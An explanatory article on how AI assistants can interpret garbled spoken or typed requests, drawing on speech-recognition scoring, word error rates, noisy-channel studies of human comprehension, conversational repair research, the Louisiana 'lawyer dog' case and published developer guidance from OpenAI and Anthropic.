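# Should AI models act on what a user probably meant when the words are garbled?

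## How does a request get garbled, and what can a model do with it?

A garbled request is a spoken or typed request that reaches an AI system with some of its words wrong, invented, cut off or missing. The person usually had something definite in mind, but the system has only the damaged words, the conversation and general knowledge to work from. It can respond to what the person most plausibly meant (charitable reconstruction), respond to the words exactly as they arrived (a literal reading), or ask the person to repeat, spell or confirm something (clarification). When assistants only answered questions, a bad choice led to a silly answer and another try. Assistants now also send messages, change bookings and charge cards, so a bad choice can do more harm.

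### Where the damage happens

Users often garble requests themselves. A person may mispronounce a word ("hyper-bowl" for "hyperbole") or use a malapropism, a wrong word that sounds like the right one ("old-timers' disease" for Alzheimer's disease). Someone typing may ask for "flights form Oslo", which a simple spelling checker will miss because "form" is a word. The worst slip is leaving out "not". In "Do send this to the client yet", the word "yet" hints at the mistake. Without it, nothing in the sentence shows that the writer meant the opposite.

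A request can also be garbled after the user has said it correctly. Speech passes through a microphone, perhaps a phone line, and usually a speech recogniser, software that turns speech into text. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) lists background noise, accents and dialects, and specialised or rare terms as the usual problems. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) gives an example where a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty came out as one about the "first dynasty". The two phrases sound much closer in Korean than in English.

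Requests can get cut off when a voice system misjudges whether the user has finished. A common method is to wait for silence. In OpenAI's live voice interface, half a second of silence ends the user's turn by default, according to the company's *Server events*. Someone reading an order number off a crumpled letter could easily pause for longer than that. Developers can shorten the wait to get quicker replies, but this makes the system more likely to interrupt a user who has only paused. An alternative setting uses a model to estimate whether the speaker is done, and it waits longer after a trailing "uhhm".

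Some words are spelled as the user intended but mean nothing to the model, because they are new, rare or made up. Suppose a family calls sausages "spizzles", and someone types "add spizzles to the shopping list". The model can copy the word onto the list, and correcting it would do harm. If the user asks for a spizzle recipe, though, the model needs to know what the word means. In speech, the problem can start before the request reaches the model, because the speech recogniser may not transcribe the unusual word.

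### What reaches the model

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes the main ways to build a system that people talk to. In a cascade, which OpenAI calls a "chained voice pipeline", a recogniser transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third program speaks it. A speech-to-speech model takes in the audio directly and answers in audio. OpenAI's GPT-Live is somewhere between the two. A live model listens and talks but hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which depends on what the live model passes along.

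Cascades are popular because developers can inspect the text, run checks on it and swap out any stage. But in a transcript, a mumbled word that the recogniser could barely make out looks the same as one the user spoke clearly. The transcript also leaves out hesitation, stress and background noise. A speech-to-speech model at least receives these cues. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* mentions tone and inflection as extra information that speech-to-speech provides.

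Jung and Choi measured how much accuracy language models lose when they answer spoken questions from a transcript. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels, ran the result through a recogniser, and gave the transcripts to four language models along with a passage containing the answer. The models differed in overall skill, but they kept similar shares of their scores on the original written questions, about 96% under moderate noise and 67% under the heaviest. A stronger language model could not recover what the transcript had lost, and warning the models about recognition errors did not reliably help. Jung and Choi then compared a cascade, which transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, with a model that took the audio directly and had roughly the same language model inside. The direct model answered 76.1% of questions exactly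 right on clean speech, against 72.3% for the cascade, and 55.5% against 45.6% in the heaviest noise.

That result comes from one direct-audio model tested on synthetic voices, and other evidence points the other way. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one speech model, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from a matching cascade, as if it were transcribing the speech internally, and that cascades did better than direct models in background noise. It also found that current speech models retain information about how someone is speaking but fail to use it. So audio gives a model the chance to register doubt, but training determines whether the model uses that chance.

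Models that work directly from audio can still get exact words wrong. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speech model correctly identified the kind of task the user wanted but replaced "rap" with "rock". A cascade can copy "rap" from the transcript if the transcript is correct.

Speech-to-speech systems may also display a transcript, which causes confusion. In OpenAI's system, a separate recogniser produces the transcript, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as guidance, not as a precise record of what the model heard. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes a caller whose words appeared as "I had otoo accident" while the voice model replied, correctly, about an auto accident. Sathurshanath, in *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, described saying "My wifi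 doesn't work" and seeing "My wife isn't well" on the screen, although the model answered the question about the wifi. Anyone who later reads such a transcript will judge the reply against words the model wasn't responding to.

### Ranked guesses and confidence scores

A recogniser does not go straight from sound to one sentence. Many recognisers build up several candidate transcripts in parallel, one piece of a word at a time, and keep the ones with the best running totals. What comes out at the end is a ranked list, known in the trade as an n-best list. A further program can then re-rank the list using a language model's sense of which sentences are likely. Peyghan and colleagues describe the usual way to score a candidate, a weighted sum. For a transcript $T$ of $n$ words and a recording $A$, it comes to:

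$$\text{score}(T) = w \log P(T) + (1-w) \log P(A \mid T) + b\,n$$

$P(A \mid T)$ measures how well the audio fits the transcript, and $P(T)$ measures how likely the transcript is as language, regardless of the audio. The weight $w$ sets the balance between them, and the last term adjusts for length by applying a reward or penalty $b$ for each word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caller asks for a table and the recogniser's list includes both "fifteen" and "fifty". The audio slightly favours "fifty", with a log-probability of −4.0 against −4.2, but a table for fifteen is the likelier request as language, at −7.5 against −9.0. With $w$ at 0.3 and the same length term for both, "fifteen" scores −5.19 and "fifty" scores −5.50. A basic cascade then passes only "fifteen" to the language model, with no sign that the two were close. The recogniser has therefore done a kind of charitable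 reconstruction before the language model receives any text. The same arithmetic works against rare words. A surname or drug name that hardly ever occurs in text has a low $P(T)$, so a common word that sounds similar can beat it even when the user spoke clearly.

Recognisers can also attach a confidence score to a word or a whole transcript, which estimates the probability that it is right. The simplest word score averages the probabilities that the recogniser gave to each piece of the word as it wrote it. A good score is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the words scored 0.9 should be correct. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, note that modern recognisers typically overestimate their certainty. On clean audiobook recordings, they found that simple word scores were off by 1.67 percentage points on average, but most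 words in an audiobook are easy and dominate that average. In the worst group of scores, the gap was 17.91 points. Jia and Van hamme's method, which also uses the rankings from the search, cut that to 8.17.

Scores can also be too low. A piece that ranked second at its step can never score above one half, even if it is right in context. The most awkward gap is deleted words, which leave nothing to score. Jia and Van hamme had to leave deletions out of their experiments for this reason. If the recogniser drops a "not", every remaining word may still have a high score.

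Commercial products pass on some of this information. Google Cloud's speech recogniser can return a list of alternative transcripts, but it gives a confidence score only for the top one, and the documentation warns that the score is "not guaranteed to be accurate". A score of 0.0 means that the system set no score, not that the transcript is certainly wrong. In a cascade, the score can't help the language model unless the developer passes it along.

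### One wrong word in ten

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. Someone prepares a correct transcript, lines it up with the recogniser's version, and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to get from one to the other. With $N$ words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Take a request of ten words: "do not book the early train to Leeds on Friday".

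| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not book early train to Leeds on Friday | "the" deleted | 1/10 = 10% | None |
| do book the early train to Leeds on Friday | "not" deleted | 1/10 = 10% | Reversed |
| don't book the early train to Leeds on Friday | "do" replaced, "not" deleted | 2/10 = 20% | None |

By this measure, the transcript that gets the user an unwanted train ticket is twice as good as the one that only contracts two words. Errors that don't involve negation can be dangerous too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, give the example of "depart at fifteen" turning into "depart at fifty". *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares a recogniser that writes "playing" for the name "Patrick" with one that writes "Patricia". Both have the same error rate, but "playing" is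 likely to look odd where a name belongs, so a model might well query it. "Patricia" makes sense there, so the message goes to the wrong person.

A low word error rate means a recogniser makes few mistakes overall, but it reveals little about whether the wrong word in a particular request was "the" or "not", so researchers have tried to measure the errors that matter. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) applies the same formula a second time to sums of money alone, since mistakes there can cost money in a negotiation. For medical conversations, *Beyond WER* (2026) reports the share of dialogues in which a relevant finding flips between present and absent, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". Lu and colleagues sort errors by whether they change only the wording, change how a listener takes the sentence without changing the outcome,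 or change what finally gets decided or done. This last distinction is the useful one for garbled requests in general, including typed ones.

### What a model can do

Suppose a voice assistant receives "turn off the lice in the kitchen". It has five options.

- It can reconstruct silently: the kitchen lights go off and the assistant never mentions lice.
- It can reconstruct and say so: "Turning off the kitchen lights."
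- It can read the words literally and reply that lice have no off switch, or offer advice on pest control.
- It can ask: "Did you mean the lights?"
- It can stay silent, on the theory that the sound came from a television.

Silently acting on a guess is the fastest option and, when the guess is right, the most pleasant. Stating the guess adds a few words but gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. If the action can't be undone, the model must state its guess before acting. Taking the words literally is right for a transcription service and for a request like "add spizzles to the shopping list", though it seems foolish here.

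A model can ask the user to repeat only the part of a request it missed. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* gives the example of a caller whose audio cuts off after "Check order three one-". The recommended reply tells the caller that only part of the number came through and asks for it digit by digit. The guide also gives the model a tool called `wait_for_user`, which lets it stay silent during hold music, side conversations and other sound not addressed to it. If the user is clearly talking to the assistant but the words are unintelligible, OpenAI wants the model to ask a question instead. The choice between acting and asking depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

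### Words, meaning and purpose

The right response also depends on whether the uncertainty is about the person's words, their meaning or the person's purpose. Someone might ask over a bad line, "How do I get rid of a mole?" They may have said "mould", which could be a close second on the speech recogniser's list. If they did say "mole", they could mean a mark on the skin, an animal under the lawn or a spy in the office. And if they meant a mark on the skin, they might be preparing for a doctor's appointment or planning to cut it off with a kitchen knife tonight.

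The words, the meaning and the purpose of a request are each settled by different evidence. Repeating the question more clearly settles only the words. Earlier talk of the garden would settle the meaning. The purpose may not show in the request at all, and even a perfect recogniser would not supply it. In typed requests the characters are certain, but the intended word may not be. With "old-timers' disease", the model can have every word right and still need to work out that the user means Alzheimer's. If a "not" is missing, the model can assign high confidence to its reading of all three and still be wrong.

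The uncertainties also compound. If a model has an 80% chance of getting the words right, a 90% chance of getting the meaning right given those words, and a 90% chance of getting the purpose right given that meaning, its chance of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. A recogniser's confidence score, even a well-calibrated one, covers only the words.

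## How do people work out what a speaker meant?

People often understand garbled sentences, mostly without noticing that they have corrected them. If a dinner guest asks "Can you sass the palt?", someone will pass the salt. That person has switched two sounds back and has also understood a question about ability as a request. People interpret the question as a request even when the words are correct, as in "Can you pass the salt?"

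### What words mean and what speakers mean

The philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of this gap between words and meaning in *Meaning* (1957). He first set aside the sense in which spots mean measles, which has nothing to do with communication and applies only if the patient has measles. A person can mean something false by a remark, and what they mean depends on what they intend. On Grice's account, the speaker intends to produce some response in the listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. A host who yawns at midnight because she is tired means nothing by it, though her guests may draw conclusions. If she yawns loudly in their direction so that they will realise she wants them gone, she means that it is time to leave.

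Philosophers distinguish speaker-meaning, which is what someone means on a particular occasion, from sentence-meaning, which is what the sentence itself means no matter who uses it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, someone uses a question to request salt, so the sentence-meaning is a question but the speaker-meaning is a request. Grice held that speaker-meaning is more basic, and that sentences have their meanings because of what people mean when they use them.

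In the salt example, the speaker chooses correct words but intends something slightly different from what they literally mean. In a garbled request, the words themselves are wrong, and it is less obvious how to describe their meaning.

### Mrs Malaprop

Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* opens with Goodman Ace, a writer of radio comedies whose conversation was full of phrases like "a baffle of wits". Ace did this on purpose and most people do it by accident, but listeners understand either way. Davidson explains that the standard meaning would be absurd, so the listener suspects a trick or a mistake and uses the similar sound to find the right word. It doesn't matter much who is in error, or whether anyone is. Davidson admits that when he first read an article about Ace, he wrongly believed "malaprop" could not be used as an ordinary noun, but he understood the article anyway.

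The essay's title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Davidson used her example to argue against the common view that people understand speech by applying a shared system of words and rules they learned in advance.

The argument depends on a distinction between what Davidson calls the listener's prior theory and passing theory. The prior theory is how the listener is prepared to interpret this speaker before she speaks, and the passing theory is how the listener actually interprets her on this occasion. Someone meeting Mrs Malaprop for the first time has a prior theory on which "epitaphs" are inscriptions on tombs. If that person understands her, "epitaphs" means epithets in the passing theory, perhaps for only one sentence. Communication succeeds when speaker and listener arrive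 at the same passing theory. But nobody can have learned that theory beforehand, since it includes a use of "epitaph" that came up a moment ago. What people did learn beforehand varies from person to person, and a listener also expects different things of different speakers, so speaker and listener need not share the theories they started with. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", at least if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have taken it to be.

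On this view, a speaker can give a word a new meaning only if the speaker believes the listener has enough clues to work it out. Someone who asks their family for "spizzles" at breakfast meets this condition, but may not meet it when typing the word to a stranger. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson replies that Humpty Dumpty can't have meant that, because he knew Alice had no way of telling. The philosopher Keith Donnellan, answering a critic who had accused him of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory, pointed out that he could now end his reply with "There's glory for you" and readers would understand him, because they had the clues Alice lacked.

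One objection is that Davidson moves too quickly from what Mrs Malaprop means to what her words mean. Philosophers who think convention fixes word meanings can say that she meant epithets, that her words meant epitaphs, and that Grice's distinction already covers the case. The mismatch also explains why the line is funny. A listener must already know both words to get from "epitaphs" to "epithets". Davidson grants that earlier learning is essential but denies that it is enough, because no strict rules lead from the prior theory to the passing one.

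This dispute matters less than it seems to for someone who has to act on a request, because both sides agree about what Mrs Malaprop wanted. It matters more to people outside the conversation. Someone who overhears it or reads a record of it later may lack the clues the speaker was counting on and can't ask for more. They have to rely mostly on the ordinary meanings of the words, so convention plays a bigger role than Davidson's two-person examples suggest.

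Davidson also thought this process could no more be reduced to rules than the invention of scientific theories could. Psychologists have made more progress than he expected. They can predict fairly well when people will interpret a sentence as meaning something other than what it literally says, though they don't have a complete method for understanding Mrs Malaprop.

### The noisy channel

The psychologists' account borrows from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on sending messages over unreliable lines. Noise is anything that can corrupt a sentence as it passes from one person to another. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives speech errors, background conversation in a café and lapses of attention as examples. Roger Levy applied the idea to reading in 2008. *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* describes his model, in which readers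 can come to doubt words they have already read. If a sentence takes a strange turn, they may suspect that an earlier "at" was really "as", and they are more likely to suspect such an error when the two words are similar.

The listener's problem is to find the intended sentence given the one that arrived:

$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{heard}) \propto P(\text{intended}) \times P(\text{heard} \mid \text{intended})$$

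The first term on the right is the prior probability, which is how likely the speaker was to intend a given sentence. The second is the probability of hearing these words if the speaker intended that sentence. A speech recogniser ranks its candidate transcripts in much the same way.

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks for a timer and the listener hears "fifty minutes". All the figures here are invented. In this kitchen, 12% of timer requests are for fifteen minutes and 1% are for fifty. When the speaker says "fifty", the listener hears "fifty" 90% of the time. When the speaker says "fifteen", the listener hears "fifty" 10% of the time. Leaving aside every other length of time, the two readings score:

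$$\text{fifteen: } 0.12 \times 0.1 = 0.012 \qquad \text{fifty: } 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$$

"Fifteen" has 0.012 out of a total of 0.021, or about 57%, so the speaker more likely said "fifteen" even though the listener heard "fifty". The sound was nine times as likely if the speaker said "fifty", but "fifteen" was twelve times as likely before the listener heard anything.

Small changes reverse the result. If the speaker has just put a tray of potatoes in the oven, and this raises the prior for fifty minutes to 0.03, "fifty" becomes more likely, at about 69%. If instead the kitchen is quieter and the listener mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" only 5% of the time, "fifty" is again more likely, at 60%. So a listener with better hearing should take strange requests more literally. An answer with a 57% probability is only a best guess, so whether to start the timer or ask first depends on how much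 harm a wrong timer would do.

### Do people really do this?

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested whether people interpret sentences in roughly this way. They showed online participants sensible and silly sentences, and after each one asked a question that revealed how the participant had understood it. For example, after "The mother gave the candle the daughter," they asked whether the daughter received something. The literal answer is no, because the candle received the daughter. A participant who answered yes had in effect put back a missing "to".

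According to the summary in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), participants took sentences that made sense literally more than 90% of the time. They did the same with "The ball kicked the girl", which is silly but needs two nouns to swap places to make sense. When adding or removing one small word would make a sentence sensible, participants chose the sensible meaning between 30% and 50% of the time. So people consider how close a meaning is to the words as well as how plausible it is.

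Participants were also more willing to restore a missing word than to discard an extra one. They more often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as missing a "to" than they read "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" as having an extra one. Gibson and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a speaker who drops a word can only drop one of the few in the sentence, while a speaker who adds one could add almost any word in the language. Any particular addition is therefore less likely than any particular omission, so an extra "to" is less plausible as a mistake than a missing one.

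Participants also departed from the literal meaning more when errors seemed likely, and less when strange meanings were common. MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* explains that people who met one silly sentence after another became reluctant to believe that all of them were mistakes, and looked for a meaning in them. Zhan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which listeners took implausible sentences literally less often when the speaker had a foreign accent. Such correction helps when the speaker has made a slip, but it can lead listeners to misunderstand someone who meant something unusual and said it correctly.

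People seem to treat swapping two words as a distinct kind of error, which the original account of the errors people allow for left out. Gibson and colleagues had counted only added and missing words, so a swap took several edits. In a 2016 study that Zhan and colleagues discuss, Poppels and Levy tested the sentence "The package fell from the floor to the table." Correcting it by additions and deletions takes four edits, which should make people unlikely to do it, but participants often understood that the package had fallen from the table. People rarely assume a swap across the main verb, perhaps because speakers would notice if they said that a ball kicked someone. Zhan and colleagues found much the same pattern in Mandarin, in both reading and listening, with more correction in reading.

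These experiments don't show that people correct sentences accurately, because the experimenters made the sentences up and there was no speaker whose intention participants could get right. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, came closer to testing accuracy by comparing people's corrections with the mistakes that speakers actually make. They asked participants to fix sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer might have meant "is" or "gifts". Several kids are somewhat more likely to have several gifts than one, which favours "gifts", but people get the verb wrong more often than they leave the "s" off the subject, which favours "is", so both corrections are reasonable. In "The rug under the chairs are handmade", a single rug is much more likely than several, so both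 considerations favour "is".

Qian and Levy found that people's corrections broadly matched how often the two errors really occur, as well as people's expectations about gifts and rugs. People were not just looking for the smallest change, which would have made adding one letter to "gift" at least as appealing as replacing "are". This is good evidence that people know, in some sense, which slips others make. But the study covers one narrow kind of grammatical error in written English, and participants knew that each sentence contained a mistake, which can be hard to notice in ordinary conversation.

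Researchers also disagree about why people arrive at non-literal readings. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* (2025), it is well established that they do, but not why. They may misinterpret the sentence as they read it, or they may interpret it correctly and make a mistake when answering the question. In the second case, the formula could describe people's answers well without describing how they understand sentences.

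### How people ask

Participants in these experiments couldn't ask what a sentence meant, but people in conversation can, and it helps a lot. Suppose the listener with the kitchen timer asks the speaker to repeat the number and hears "fifty" again. If the two hearings are independent, "fifteen" now scores 0.12 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0012, and "fifty" scores 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0081. The probability of "fifty" rises from 43% to about 87%.

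Sociologists use the term "conversational repair" for the ways people fix trouble in hearing or understanding. The classic study is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), which used recordings of natural talk. It found that speakers mostly correct themselves, usually before the sentence is over. Listeners seldom interrupt to point out a problem, and they often pause slightly after the speaker has finished, in case a correction is coming.

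When speakers don't correct their own mistake, listeners tend to point out the problem and let them fix it, even if the listeners know the answer. In one recording, a child counting in a game of tag goes from six to "eleven, eight, nine, ten". A playmate could easily supply "seven", but asks "Eleven?" The child repeats the mistake, another playmate asks "Eleven?" again, and this time the child gets it right.

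Schegloff and colleagues rank the ways of asking for clarification by how precisely they locate the problem. "Huh?" doesn't locate it at all. "Who?" shows that it concerns a person. A partial repeat such as "All the what?" marks the exact spot. With "You mean...?", the listener offers a guess for the speaker to accept or reject. People who have to ask more than once tend to get more specific. One listener, told that somebody's cousin taught "there", asked where and was told Columbia. The listener repeated "Columbia?" and then asked whether the speaker meant Manhattan. The speaker didn't, but the wrong guess was useful because it revealed that one of them was thinking of a university and the other of a place.

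Listeners who are sure of the intended word usually respond to it without mentioning the mistake. Schegloff and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and people overwhelmingly just answer. When they do correct the speaker, they often phrase the correction as a guess, and a flat correction can come across as disagreement. Adults talking to young children seem to be an exception.

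The 1977 recordings were of English speakers. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in which someone signalled trouble with what another person had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The count leaves out trouble that listeners sorted out silently, so understanding must go wrong more often than that. The speakers were families and friends, and people may well ask for clarification less often in a shop or on the phone to a bank.

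All 12 languages had the same three basic ways of asking:

| Way of asking | Example | What the speaker usually does next |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats the whole remark |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeats or clarifies one part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Confirms the guess |

People generally made the most specific request for clarification they could. In ordinary conditions, the estimated chance that a listener would use an open request, such as "Huh?", was 39%. It rose to 78% when there was noise during the remark, and to 76% when two people had talked at once or the listener had been busy with something else. It fell to 9% when the unclear remark was an answer to a question, presumably because the listener already knew roughly what to expect.

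A listener who says "huh?" makes almost no effort, but the speaker has to repeat everything. Offering a guess takes the listener more effort, but often the speaker only has to say yes. Dingemanse and colleagues see the preference for specific questions as a kind of altruism. They also found that asking is quick, since the question and its answer together were, on average, about as long as the remark that caused the trouble. People plainly don't treat a question as a failure, though whether language models choose between open and specific questions in the same way is a separate matter.

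*Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that people on the site often start trying to clear up a misunderstanding and often don't finish. Someone who posts a question under a comment may never get a reply, whereas a person asked face to face can hardly avoid answering.

### The case for taking words as they stand

There are reasons to take words literally, even though doing so can look pedantic because people correct each other's words so readily.

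A listener who always takes the words as they stand is predictable, so speakers can check a sentence before they send it and work out afterwards what went wrong. A listener who reconstructs the intended meaning relies on assumptions about what people usually want, and the speaker can't see those assumptions. Even Davidson, who gives convention little weight, allows that people ordering a crate of lemons or directing a taxi driver may have to count on a standard interpretation, because they know so little about the person they are talking to.

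A literal reading also leaves speakers in control of their own words. People in the 1977 recordings mostly let speakers correct themselves, and a listener who silently changes a word takes away that chance. If someone dictates an angry letter and the typist assumes that "appalling" must have been "appealing", the letter will contain a claim that its author never made. If the typist instead preserves a real slip, the author can at least recognise the mistake.

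Speakers also use odd wording on purpose. Anyone who "corrects" Goodman Ace's "baffle of wits" to "battle of wits" gets the meaning but loses the joke. Listeners can also wrongly correct unusual names, family words and unusual facts. The 2025 paper on swapped words notes that participants often make errors about who did what in "The dog was bitten by the man", a correct sentence that describes a rare event.

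The timer example has the same problem. With those invented figures, a listener who always acts on the more likely reading after one hearing will never set a timer for fifty minutes, even when the speaker said "fifty" and meant it. The listener will be right more often than not, but all the mistakes here will affect people who want the less common thing. This seems the best reason to be wary of charitable reconstruction, because overall accuracy doesn't show the problem.

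Still, listeners can't rely on literal readings alone, or they would take "Can you pass the salt?" as a question about their abilities. These arguments support a presumption in favour of the speaker's words, which a listener should drop when there is good evidence of a slip. But the listener first has to know what the words were, and when speech is written down, the person or software transcribing it has already made choices about spelling and punctuation.

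### The "lawyer dog"

A Louisiana criminal case became a well-known example of literal reading gone wrong. Police interviewed Warren Demesme twice about alleged sexual misconduct with minors. Both times they told him his rights, including the right to a lawyer, and he agreed to talk. During the second interview he said that if they thought he had done it, he knew he hadn't, "so why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". The police kept questioning him. His lawyer later asked the courts to throw out his statement, arguing that the police should have stopped there.

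Many people would hear "dog" as "dawg", a casual way of addressing someone, like "mate". The ABA Journal headline *Did suspect ask for a 'lawyer dog' or a 'lawyer, dawg'?* gives both versions. The noisy-channel calculation strongly favors "lawyer, dawg", because suspects under police questioning often want lawyers and never want a dog as their lawyer. "Dog" and "dawg" can sound the same, so the sound doesn't favor the absurd reading. Whoever wrote the words down chose the spelling and left out the comma.

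The Supreme Court of Louisiana declined to review the case. The court's own ruling in *State v. Demesme* (2017) reads, in full, "Writ denied", so it did not hold that the word "dog" made the request ambiguous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that a trial court and an appeals court had already refused to throw out the statement, and that the Supreme Court turns down most such appeals without giving written reasons. One justice, Hughes, would have taken the case.

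The word "ambiguous" comes from a separate opinion by a single justice, Crichton (2017), who agreed with the denial in *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme* and called Demesme's words an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'". The opinion notes that Demesme prefaced his request with "if y'all think I did it", which could make it sound as though he wanted a lawyer only if the police really suspected him. But Crichton didn't explain which words created the doubt. Crichton never wrote that Demesme might have wanted a dog, but quoting "lawyer dog" as a unit, with no comma, invited that reading, which made the case famous. *Context is King* (Hebert, 2018), a law review note, treats the decision as denying Demesme a right because of his choice of vocabulary. That is a fair complaint about the result, but the court itself didn't give that reason.

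The conditional reading is possible but not very convincing. Police were interviewing Demesme for the second time about a serious crime, so he had good reason to think they suspected him. "Why don't you just give me a lawyer" is literally a question about reasons, much as the request for salt is literally a question about ability, but people commonly use such questions to ask for things.

However, under the Louisiana precedent that Crichton quoted, police need not stop questioning a suspect if a reasonable officer would have understood "only that the suspect *might* be invoking" the right to a lawyer. Crichton also cited a US Supreme Court case in which "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not clear enough. An officer could therefore think that a suspect probably wanted a lawyer and still be allowed to continue. The rule is predictable for police, which is one of the attractions of literal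 reading, but any doubt counts against the suspect. Friends in conversation usually want to understand each other, but the detectives here had something to gain from not understanding, since detectives may prefer to keep a suspect talking. They could have settled the matter by asking, "Do you want a lawyer?"

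## What do developers tell their models to do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published instructions that tell AI systems to work out what the person wants, or to ask, when a request is unclear. The rule in Demesme's case instead allowed police to carry on questioning. The three companies differ over how much an AI system may guess, and OpenAI's advice for voice systems looks much stricter than its rules for chat.

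### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully meet this goal. One risk the document lists is misunderstanding, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

Under the heading "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", OpenAI asks the model to consider what the user intended as well as the literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI doesn't define a robust answer, but presumably it is one that works for more than one reading of the request. For example, a model asked how to get rid of a mole could briefly cover both the skin growth and the animal.

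The same section mentions a user who forgets a "not", and another whose self-contradictory message suggests a typo. In these cases the model should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences. "Do send this to the client yet" fits the rule well, because an email is hard to take back. The rule doesn't help if there is no sign of the slip.

Another passage in the Spec seems to differ from the advice to ask. OpenAI excludes instructions that a model suspects are mistaken from those it should follow, and says models should typically ignore excluded instructions. If a model silently ignored "Do send this to the client" and the user had meant it, the user would think the email had gone out, which asking would prevent.

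But OpenAI also tells models, under "Assume best intentions", to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This assumption amounts to a prior probability, so, as with the kitchen timer, models will misread people who want something less common. OpenAI describes the assumption as a default, so evidence about a particular user should outweigh it.

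OpenAI gives its most detailed advice in a section on uncertainty. It tells the model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the answer in the conversation, files or the web before asking the user. The model should usually make an attempt and mention what would improve it, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. OpenAI's example of a serious mistake is sending an ex a text message meant for the user's spouse.

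Some of OpenAI's examples seem alike but call for different responses. A model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume the user means Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if they meant a different one. A model asked who is on the roster of "the giants" should ask which team, or cover them all, unless it remembers that the user supports the San Francisco Giants. A wrong guess would do about the same harm in both cases, since the user would get one useless reply. Perhaps OpenAI thinks one Rochester is much more likely than the others while no Giants team stands out, but it doesn't explain the difference.

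OpenAI also gives a safety reason for asking less. People who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to confirming everything, including a disastrous step. A needless question takes a few seconds to answer and can also make later questions less useful.

The rules change when the user wants the model to work on a piece of text. A model translating a letter should not change the content, even if the letter seems to be missing a "not". In a chat, it can point out the problem alongside the translation. If the output goes straight into another program, OpenAI wants the model to follow the instruction without comment, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. That keeps the program from breaking, but nobody learns about the possible mistake.

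OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mostly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, among other changes. Neither summary mentions new rules for garbled requests, although both updates included small edits. The change on false premises may matter here because a wrong word can create one. If "Austria" becomes "Australia", a user will seem to be asking who was emperor of Australia in 1900. A model that only explains that Australia had no emperor overlooks the more likely problem, which is that the user meant a different country.

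### Anthropic and Microsoft

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" could be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. If someone wants an essay to flow better, they probably don't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what the person wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

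Both of Anthropic's examples involve correctly worded requests and concern how much the person wants. But a model can also read a garbled request too literally or too liberally. Offering pest control advice to someone who wants the kitchen "lice" turned off is too literal, and changing "appalling" to "appealing" in an angry letter is too liberal. Anthropic's warning against reading too liberally is useful because a model that is good at finding plausible meanings can reinterpret almost any sentence, including one that was already right.

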